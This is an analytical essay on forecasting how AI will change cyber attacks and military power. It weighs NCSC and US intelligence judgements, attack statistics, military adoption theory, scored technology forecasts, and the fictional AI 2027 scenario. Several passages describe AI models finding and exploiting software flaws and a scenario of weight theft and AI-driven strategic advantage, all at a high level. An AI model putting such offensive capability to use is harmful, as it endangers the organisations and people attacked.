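Most of the other judgements provide little evidence about the NCSC's skill. Across the key judgements of both assessments, nine of the 14 probability terms are "almost certain". If a forecaster gives such events a 97 percent chance and they all happen, the Brier score is 0.0009, close to the perfect score of 0. The NCSC took more risk when it forecast that something was unlikely. If "unlikely" means 30 percent, that forecast scores 0.09 when the event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does.

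### Why attack counts are hard to read

In 2024 the NCSC proposed looking for increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks to tell whether attackers were using AI effectively. Its own figures show that volume can be unreliable. It classed 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports 80 in the year to August 2026. Taken as a measure of the threat, these counts would mean that it more than doubled and then fell by three-fifths, just as models became far better at hacking.

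The last figure is also hard to reconcile with what Horne said during the year. In April he reported that Britain was still handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). That rate would mean more than 120 incidents between September and then, 50% more than the total for the whole year. The NCSC may have changed its definition or counted different things. The number of incidents it helped with fell much less, from 429 to 337. Its reporting year ends on 31 August, so the annual figures stop just before the rise it described in November.

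Even with a constant definition, a count mixes the attackers' activity with the victims' ability to notice it:

recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone detects and reports

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, 1 percent succeed, and victims detect and report 30 percent of the successes. The authorities record 30 incidents a month. If attempts double while attackers get better at hiding, so that victims report only 20 percent, the count rises to 40. It would also rise to 40 if the attackers changed nothing and victims began to report 40 percent. The count grows by a third in both cases, although the number of successful attacks doubles only in the first.

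Neither the attacker's identity nor the method of entry shows whether AI was involved in an attack. Horne said in June that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, but states were attacking such targets long before they had language models. ITPro reports that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service. All four routes predate modern AI, so these figures would look much the same whether AI had sped up the attacks or played no part.

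When attackers use an AI company's service, the company has the clearest evidence because it can see their requests. Anthropic could therefore describe the Chinese campaign in detail. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such record. As attackers switch to open models, the share of incidents that investigators can tie to AI may fall even as attackers use AI more.

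It is also hard to separate the effect of AI from that of increased effort by attackers. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate had risen at least sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the rise could also come from more criminals carrying out attacks, or from one campaign against a product that many companies use.

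Measuring each attacker's productivity would distinguish these explanations better than counting attacks. If the number of criminals doubles, attacks double too, but each group still takes as long to get from first entry to stolen data. If AI is responsible, that time should shrink, and each group should be able to attack more targets a week. So the NCSC's observation that attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent is better evidence of AI's effect than the rise in their number, though the agency has given no figures for it.

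### Whether attackers or defenders gain first

Most of the argument about the balance between attackers and defenders concerns timing. In June 2026 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a short study by outside experts. It concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because their work is easier to speed up. An AI agent can search for a flaw, write an exploit and try it without asking anyone's permission. Defenders have to check whether an alarm is real, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking the systems they are protecting.

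*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, reports that AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, by letting them filter huge numbers of threats automatically. This could change, partly because the best models are expensive to run. If a thorough AI search costs $100 per machine, a company with 20,000 machines would pay $2 million each time it checked them all, while an attacker who tried 50 of them would pay $5,000. Older security software was cheap enough to run on every machine, so defenders did not have to choose which ones to check.

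The study also raises a strategic concern about cyberattacks in war. They played a fairly modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because a sophisticated operation takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and is hard to coordinate with an army's movements. If AI could do that work in days, a state could prepare attacks on power or communications as part of an invasion. An attacking state could then achieve more, even if the average company became safer.

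Those who expect defenders to do well reply that AI also finds and repairs flaws. A software maker that finds a flaw in its own code can fix it for every customer, which weakens the argument about cost. Anthropic gave selected organisations, including Amazon, early access to Claude Mythos through its Project Glasswing. The company says the model can find and exploit thousands of flaws in major operating systems, including flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Project DROMOS, a pilot by Britain's NCSC in which frontier AI found hundreds of potential flaws in government code. Neither result shows how many flaws the owners have repaired.

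Defenders could end up less exposed even if AI speeds up attackers more. Suppose attackers start exploiting a newly published flaw after five days and an organisation takes 30 days to install the fix, leaving it exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the organisation's to 15, the exposure falls to 14 days, although attackers became five times faster and defenders only twice as fast. This is because attackers had at most five days to save, while the organisation saved 15. But if the organisation still takes 30 days, its exposure rises to 29 days, and cheap automation lets many more attackers exploit the flaw during that time.

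The attacks of autumn 2026 support the view that attackers gain first, at least against weak targets. The attackers used penetration-testing tools that the victims could have run on themselves to find their weak passwords and exposed systems, but the victims had either not looked or not acted on what they found. Horne blames decades of "tech on the cheap". Old equipment is also hard to repair, and techUK reports that a British government plan published in January 2026 puts such legacy systems at around 28 percent of the technology estate.

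The balance will therefore probably shift at different times for different organisations. A large software company with early access to the best models may already be safer than it was two years ago, while a small water utility with unsupported control equipment is probably worse off. The NCSC forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI and a larger number that don't, which fits this pattern better than a single date for the whole country.

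The National Academies expect AI to help defenders more in the longer term. Defenders can see their whole networks, knowledge an attacker would find hard to match, so they could have AI look for flaws, repair them and watch for intruders continuously. Paul England, a co-author of the study, calls the longer-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026). He sees the main task as shortening the period before then, but the study gives no estimate of its length.

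### How precisely the assessments commit themselves

The US intelligence agencies released their latest annual threat assessment on 18 March 2026. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) describes it as covering the coming year. In her statement presenting it, Gabbard said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain", and that attackers and defenders would both use AI to work faster. She did not say by how much or when. She did give figures and a date for missiles, forecasting that the number able to threaten the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

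Analysts can estimate missile production from factories and tests, but they have no equivalent for AI-enabled hacking. The National Academies found no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyber operations or how fast it is changing. Still, Gabbard called "likely" what the NCSC had called almost certain two years earlier. The two agencies may not disagree, because she did not tie "likely" to a range of probabilities. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the American assessment understates cyber risks, but the assessment's loose wording makes that difficult to prove or refute.

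Gabbard warned of a threat to encryption, but attributed it to quantum computers. Less than nine months later, AI models found weaknesses in existing cryptography without a quantum computer.

| Assessment | Deadline | Range for "likely" | Claim that events could most clearly refute |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | 2025, or two years | 55 to 75% | Advanced uses unlikely before 2025 |
| NCSC, May 2025 | 2027 | 55 to 75% | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely |
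| NCSC, November 2026 | 2028 | 55 to 75% | AI-powered malware highly likely in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | None for AI and cyber | Not given | AI likely to accelerate cyber threats |
| National Academies, June 2026 | "Near term" | Not given | Attackers likely to gain first |

The National Academies study gives no dates or probabilities either, perhaps partly because its terms of reference rule out formal findings, conclusions and recommendations. It is more useful for explaining why attack work is easier to speed up, and planners can check that explanation against new tools as they appear.

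The NCSC's newest forecast, published with its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), predicts a more specific event than its earlier ones. According to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, the agency considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It gives the same probability to Russia and China using AI more routinely in cyber operations. TechUK's summary describes the ransomware attack only as "likely", which means a 55–75 percent chance on the yardstick, compared with 80–90 percent for "highly likely".

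One ransomware attack on one hospital could be enough to make the forecast correct, so planners can learn little from it about how much damage to expect. The ambiguity of "AI-powered" is a bigger problem. If the term includes malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help, such an attack may already have happened without anyone being able to tell. If it includes only malware that queries a model while running, investigators are more likely to find traces, but such an attack is also less likely. The NCSC will probably hold most of the evidence when an attack comes, and unless it publishes its criteria beforehand, it will be judging its own forecast.

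## Military fielding and the record of military technology forecasts

A criminal group can use an AI hacking tool the day it downloads it, but armed forces often take years to bring a new technology into regular use. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that his department had failed to field small drones as quickly or in the numbers modern war requires (Military Times, *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices*, 2025). Missing technology can't explain the shortage, because America's adversaries were already making millions of cheap drones.

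### What delays a capable system

Many military tasks need data that general models were not trained on. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives the example of missile warning. Detecting a Russian launch faster takes specialised data, which a chatbot trained on the internet lacks. Much of that data is simulated, because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack.

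Finding the data alone can take months. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes how US Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the air force's equipment, plans to adopt AI in four phases. The command will first list its data and skills, which should take about six months, then set up an organisation, train its staff and finally promote approved AI tools. Each phase has to meet set criteria before the next begins. If the other three phases take as long as the first, the plan, dated September 2026, will finish in September 2028.

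New software also has to work with existing equipment. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that lets one operator direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The competition was still running in November, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Although the product is only software, it has to control vehicles that were never designed to work together, and the companies have to show that it can in live tests with operators.

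Military testing is harder than commercial testing because an enemy will try to jam or deceive the system. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected even image recognition, which has obvious civilian uses, to need extra protection before soldiers could rely on it.

Soldiers can also trust a system too much, which Horowitz calls automation bias. If a program is right 80 percent of the time but its users treat it as 95 percent accurate, they will expect 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and get 200. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. A short introductory course could therefore increase overtrust. The problem also grows as programs improve, since people soon notice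 when a program is wrong half the time. Still, Horowitz argues that a program should be compared with whoever did the job before, since tired people watching screens also make mistakes.

A force that has solved these problems still needs a way of fighting that uses the new equipment well. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to combine them. The force also needs enough of the equipment at the right time. Ryan reports in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said in September 2026 that better drones sometimes appear before the army has finished buying the previous kind. A large order costs less per drone, but thousands of the drones may be obsolete when they arrive.

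### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, offers a way to predict which forces will overcome these obstacles. In his adoption-capacity theory, a state needs enough money to buy or build a new technology, and enough organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has a commercial market. The difficulty of the organisational change depends on how far it disrupts what a force sees as its main task, and on whether it threatens the status of an elite such as fighter pilots.

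A cheap innovation that needs little reorganisation spreads quickly, so nobody keeps an advantage for long. An expensive one favours rich states. The balance of power is most likely to shift when an innovation requires deep reorganisation, because established militaries struggle to reorganise. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier, but it was committed to battleships and at first used carrier planes mainly to help battleships aim. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

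The theory makes different predictions for two uses of AI.

| | Software that helps analysts | Large numbers of autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Developers have already paid to train the model; users pay for access and computing | Each drone can be cheap, but a war uses up huge numbers |
| Commercial market | Strong for reading images and text | Strong for small aircraft, weaker for protection against jamming |
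| Organisational change | Small, if analysts keep their existing jobs | New units, careers and tactics, and less status for pilots |
| Expected adoption | Fast | Slow for an established force in peacetime |

In 2018 Horowitz used Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, as his example of a technology that is easy for a military to adopt. It threatened no prestigious career and did not change how the armed services were organised. His example of a hard case was the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, which the US military declined to fund further. Some decision-support software would also be hard to adopt. For instance, a program that coordinates an entire battle has no close civilian equivalent, and using it would require new specialists and different routes to promotion.

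The record since then mostly fits these predictions. American staff got AI software well before American squads got enough drones. But Congress had required restrictions on buying Chinese drones and parts, which could also explain the delay because they would have slowed even a very adaptable army.

The theory's weak point is that forecasters have to measure organisational capacity before they know the result. Horowitz warns that arguments about a military's culture risk becoming circular, because it can be hard to tell whether a force is able to adopt something until it has tried. In a debate on H-Diplo, an online forum for scholars of international history and security, critics object to his use of a group's age to measure its flexibility in a study of terrorist groups, and think size is a better measure. Both measures predict trouble with adoption for the US armed forces, which are old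 and large, but they would give different predictions for a new but very large force.

### Announcements, purchases and combat use

Plans, contracts and battlefield use are different kinds of evidence about military AI, though reports often treat them as the same kind of progress. An announcement shows what leaders intend, and a purchase shows that they will spend money. Combat use shows that at least one unit found the system worth trying, but none of the three shows how much difference the system made.

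The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is still mainly an announcement. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November calls for officials to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and propose a commander to the president by 7 January, and for the command to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

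The president can create the command under existing law, but its commander needs Senate confirmation and its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress looks weak. The memo's fallback is for the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has. So some headquarters will probably exist by the deadline, perhaps with fewer powers than Hegseth wants. That would not amount to fielding, because a headquarters can open on time while most units still lack drones.

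The army's plans are easier to check. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered officials to give priority to buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system no later than fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028. These include artillery, combat vehicles, resupply boats and machines that clear minefields, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The army also has to fit them into at least six types of unit and add drone and robotics specialists. An earlier target, which Hegseth set in July 2025, is due within weeks. He ordered that every squad have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with units in the Indo-Pacific first, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*. A squad that has received drones but never trained with them should not count as having met that target.

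Software has moved faster. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, notes that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and that by March 2026 it had given frontier AI tools to millions of staff. The US military also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as it began operations in Iran in February 2026. This is evidence of combat use, but it doesn't show whether Claude improved any decision or only reduced clerical work.

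Sullivan reports that the AI targeting systems Israel used in Gaza helped its military go from identifying 50 targets a year to 100 a day, a more than 700-fold increase. This figure measures output, while the systems' accuracy is disputed and outsiders cannot check it. If the share of wrong targets stayed the same, their number also rose more than 700-fold. Even if every target was lawful, more strikes can mean more civilian deaths, because the law weighs expected civilian harm for each strike separately.

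Ukraine offers the clearest estimate of an effect in combat. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot near the end of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If a drone costs c and hits with probability p, then on average

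cost per hit = c / p

A force needs about seven drones for each hit at a success rate of 15 percent, but only 1.3 at 75 percent. If guidance raised the price of a drone from $500 to $800 (invented figures), the cost per hit would still fall from about $3,300 to $1,100. An army short of drones or pilots would gain even more, because the same number of flights would produce five times as many hits.

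Those success rates don't come from a controlled trial. Crews may save guided drones for clear targets in good weather, and a hit doesn't always destroy a vehicle. AI also isn't the only way to resist jamming, since drones that trail a fibre-optic cable do too. Ukraine could produce better evidence, because a government-backed programme already lets foreign companies test weapons at the front and collect performance data. Randomly assigning guided and unguided drones to crews attacking similar targets would largely show how much guidance improves results.

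A drone with terminal guidance is also far from being able to find and choose its own targets. In December 2026 a former Ukrainian adviser said drones still lack full autonomy, according to a headline published alongside Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*.

| Case | Stage | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced, due October 2027 | None yet |
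| US Army autonomous vehicles and artillery | Ordered, due by September 2028 | None yet |
| Software to direct mixed drone fleets | In competition | Results not yet published |
| Frontier models for Pentagon staff | Bought and distributed | Unknown |
| Claude in operations against Iran | Reported combat use | Unknown |
| Israeli targeting systems | Combat use | Far more targets, accuracy disputed |
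| Terminal guidance in Ukraine | Combat use | Hit rate up roughly fivefold, by one estimate |

Ukraine's speed in fielding new technology is a poor guide to how fast a country at peace will field it. Ryan, a retired Australian general, observes that war has sped up modernisation in Ukraine and Russia, while Western forces have often failed to match that pace. Soldiers under attack accept unproven equipment and find out within days whether it works. Forecasters should therefore state whether their estimates for American or European armies assume a war.

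### How forecasts for 2020 turned out

Armed forces have long forecast technology decades ahead. Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, checked a set of these forecasts in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They searched for publications from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and chose five sets of sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as a prediction that a tank munition would be laser-guided. They left out naval, air, nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, and anything too vague to judge.

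Ten senior army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge on a scale from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements, mostly by taking the prevailing view and giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable assessors. A technology counted as available if any advanced country had a working system that had passed its tests, if a company sold it, or if a force used it, even experimentally.

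The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects.

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

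The three information categories averaged 0.87 over 38 statements, and the four physical categories averaged 0.65 over 43. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. Its author suggested that computing had followed steady trends that forecasters could already see in 1967.

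The lowest score in the table, for weapons against visible targets, is partly a result of how the list was made. That category has only nine statements, and four of them form two nearly opposite pairs. For example, one forecaster expected a powerful laser on a combat aircraft, and another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Each pair would score about half whatever happened. This makes the gap between information and physical technologies look somewhat larger, though it probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

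These results are little help with forecasts for the next three years, for which timing is the main difficulty. A technology that was ready in 2005 earned the same score as one that became ready in 2019, so a forecast could be 14 years off without scoring lower. A stricter study cited by Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as correct only if the event came early or late by no more than 30 percent of the forecast period. That allows an error of seven and a half years for a 25-year forecast, but only about 11 months for a three-year forecast. By that standard, 38 or 39 percent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

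A technology can also be ready long before an army fields it. One of the 81 statements was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, and six of eight assessors gave it full marks by 2018. The US Army now hopes to field autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal 2028. "Unmanned" can mean remotely controlled, so the match isn't exact, but the comparison suggests that a decade can pass between a working system and an army's regular use of it. Kott and Perconti deliberately excluded fielding because it depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out.

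The study also leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. A score of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. If another 60 important technologies appeared that no forecaster had mentioned, the forecasters foresaw only about half of what arrived. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their work. It matters especially for security, because an unexpected weapon may do more damage than one that arrives later than predicted. They also did not compare the forecasters with a simple rule, such as predicting that everything already in a laboratory would be ready in 25 years, which might have scored well too.

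### A forecast about AI from 2017

In their Harvard study *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared AI with four technologies that had already transformed security: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They argued that future progress in AI would matter at least as much as these had.

All four comparisons are with technologies that succeeded, so they can't show how often a promising technology disappoints. They also differ in how easily states can control them. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, which helps states control and monitor them, while hacking tools are easy to copy and hide. AI resembles both. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but open-weight developers have matched many capabilities within months, and anyone can copy their models.

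Several of Allen and Chan's expectations look accurate nine years later. They thought existing machine learning could automate much of satellite image analysis and network defence. They also thought hacking operations that then needed many skilled people might become largely automated and easy to buy. In 2026, attackers could download such tools for free. They expected commercial technology to give weak states and armed groups a form of long-range precision strike. Cheap drones have done that, though AI is only partly responsible, because many of them navigate by satellite to fixed coordinates.

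Allen and Chan's warning about forged audio and video is harder to judge. They expected forgeries to improve and undermine trust in many institutions. Forgeries did improve, but Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Allen and Chan may have been right about the technology and too pessimistic about its effects, or the effects may come later.

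The study gave no probabilities or deadlines for its main expectations, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. A reader in 2017 could have learned from it which subjects to watch, but not whether to prepare for 2020 or 2030.

### Will AI spread slowly or upset the timetable?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take a long time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually, and separates invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Most of the progress so far has been invention. In slides based on the essay and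 with the same title, Narayanan adds that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

The argument fits armies fairly well, since they need tested products, trained users and new habits. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that military AI has unusual dynamics and needs separate analysis. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, thinks it will spread faster than civilian AI because military leaders fear falling behind a rival, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the loss when systems fail, and secrecy hides mistakes that courts or customers would otherwise expose. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts imperfect systems because it considers delay more dangerous, and it threatens to cut funding for exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

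His examples are stronger evidence of rapid adoption than of rapid gains in military power. The incentive to buy quickly may even reduce those gains if units adopt tools to protect their budgets and no outsider can check the results.

Generous and colleagues, writing at Los Alamos, think an adversary's scientific discoveries could upset defence plans even if armies adopt AI slowly. Besides the fast weather model, they cite advances in biology and materials. The best programs predicted the shapes of the most complex proteins with about 14 percent accuracy in 1994 and 32 percent by 2016. At that rate, programs would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a few years after 2016. Another AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken 160 years at the previous rate of 2,500 a year.

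Someone still has to make a predicted compound in a laboratory, find out whether it would work as armour, and manufacture it. Generous and colleagues also complain that slow purchasing and a shortage of computers keep the best models out of much American defence work, so they agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions adopt AI slowly. The two groups disagree about whether institutions need to adopt AI widely before it matters. A new drone army requires wide adoption, but a method for finding submarines may require only one research team, and then a navy with suitable sensors.

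Neither side has published dated forecasts for the next three years. The table shows what their arguments seem to imply.

| By the end of 2029 | If diffusion stays slow | If AI upsets the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| AI software for staff | Nearly everyone has it, mostly for existing tasks | Research teams also use thousands of agents to search for new weapons and weaknesses |
| Autonomous units | Some exist, but careers and tactics are still changing | Much the same |
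| Long-lived systems | Changes follow existing plans | A discovery forces at least one expensive, unplanned change |

The middle row is nearly the same for both views, so a late or disappointing drone command would not help to decide between them, but the outcome in the last row would. The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 already count in favour of the Los Alamos view, because they led two companies to bring forward a costly change before any army had adopted anything. But encryption is an unusually favourable case, since a computer can check a solution with little computation. A comparable surprise in materials or undersea sensing would be much stronger evidence.

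*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on an online forum, makes the related objection that effects which arrive gradually at first may not continue to do so. This is logically correct, but it gives a planner no date for the change. Narayanan and Kapoor are also cautious about dates, and regard the social effects of AI as hard to predict even three to five years ahead.

### Why software can skip some of the delays

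Software needs no factory, and an organisation can copy it to every user in a day. Officials can also shorten the approval process. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that new Pentagon guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September, eight days after the department's chief information officer signed it. Cyberattacks avoid even more of the usual delays because most of the equipment they need is the target's own computers.

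Some software is quicker to adopt than others. A tool that summarises reports can run on computers that staff already have, use documents they already hold, and leave a person to correct its errors. Software that coordinates drones needs reliable radios, compatible vehicles and months of trials. In three years, several generations of summarising tools could reach users, while drone software might get through one round of testing and purchase.

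Software can also change equipment that is already in service. Horowitz gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone flown by a remote pilot. A version flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside. A state that already owned hundreds of suitable drones could therefore gain a new capability through an update, once it had tested the software and trained its crews. Satellite counts of the aircraft would not change, so foreign analysts would have to look for indirect signs, such as one crew controlling several drones in an exercise, or drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut their links.

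## Dated scenarios of strategic advantage

Forecasters can use trend lines to estimate when an AI system will be able to break into a well-defended network, but not to predict what rival governments will do once one of them has such a system. Some forecasters write dated scenarios to try to fill that gap. They give a capability to particular actors, decide how each would respond, and follow the consequences to a strategic result. They also have to make assumptions they can't test beforehand, such as whether a president would take over an AI company or a rival would steal its best model.

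The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) sets out a scenario of strategic advantage almost month by month to the end of 2027. Its five authors, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, a race and a slowdown, and chose precise numbers so that readers could later check who was right.

### From automated research to advantage

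The plot depends on a number the authors call the AI R&D progress multiplier. It is how many weeks of ordinary progress in AI algorithms a company makes in one week with AI's help. These are the main steps for security:

- Late 2026: the US Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Slow procurement holds the work back.
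- January 2027: a new model triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research, and the company decides not to release it.
- February 2027: the president considers nationalising OpenBrain but only tightens its security requirements. China steals the model's weights. American cyberattacks in retaliation do little damage.
- March 2027: a newer model takes over OpenBrain's programming.
- August 2027: the multiplier reaches 25 in the United States and 10 in China. American officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent defenceless, and the Pentagon drafts plans to strike Chinese data centres.
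- December 2027: OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

The numbers on hacking come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Its hacking horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, where length is the time a top team of five professionals takes to do the task.

| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
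|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon, leading US company | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Hacking horizon, leading Chinese company | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Multiplier, leading US company | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |

The figures up to 2026 come from a logistic curve fitted to scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition tasks. The curve reaches 100 percent in December 2026. The hardest task took the fastest human team 25 hours. Dean divides this by five to get the five-hour horizon, because competition organisers choose solvable problems, while real attackers often have to try several approaches.

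Cybench cannot measure anything beyond a perfect score, so for 2027 Dean assumes that hacking ability rises with the research multiplier. During 2026 the American horizon doubles every 4.6 months, close to the 4.7 months that AISI estimated from its own tests. Between August and December 2027 it doubles about every two weeks. No hacking data support the two-week rate, which depends entirely on the forecast of faster AI research.

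Dean also used polls from two security workshops. In the larger one, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. This supports the theft in his scenario but not its date of February 2027, almost three years before that deadline. In the other workshop, about ten people guessed how much better one side's hacking AI would have to be to seriously slow the other side's research. Dean took their answers to mean a horizon 10 to 50 times longer, and he relied on that range to convert hacking skill into a strategic result. The American lead in the table reaches 50 times in December 2027, when he has American sabotage cutting the pace of Chinese AI research by 40 percent.

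### Comparing the scenario with events

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70 to 90 percent of that pace. The table adds what had happened by early December.

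| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| Best AI solves 80% of Cybench by December 2025 | Published score of 82% |
| Five-hour hacking horizon by December 2026 | Nobody has measured it in this form |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026 | Passed |
| Chinese models trail by about six months | About seven months |
| Other American companies trail the leader by 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
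| Pentagon expands its AI contracts in late 2026 | Large contracts came earlier, in mid-2025 |
| Leading company can stop crime syndicates and insiders | Not by August, in the authors' judgement |
| China starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026 | No sign by August |

Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a yearly rate of $68 billion. In AISI's tests with large budgets, models had an 80 percent success rate on hacking tasks that would take a single expert about 14 hours. That isn't comparable with the scenario's figure of five hours for a team of five at 50 percent success, but it gives no reason to think that hacking has fallen behind the scenario.

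The scenario's technical claims have been more accurate than its claims about governments. Lifland and colleagues count the section on China's awakening as more of a miss. The US government acted sooner than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the president has done little more than tighten a contract by February 2027, but in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. Two or three misses are too few to judge the scenario's political forecasting, but they matter because the strategic outcome depends on governments at nearly every step.

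A pace score can be turned into new dates:

actual time = time in the scenario / pace

The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication in April 2025. If progress runs at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, this takes 43 months, until November 2028. At 65 percent, it takes 49 months, until May 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo postponed the end of the process to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

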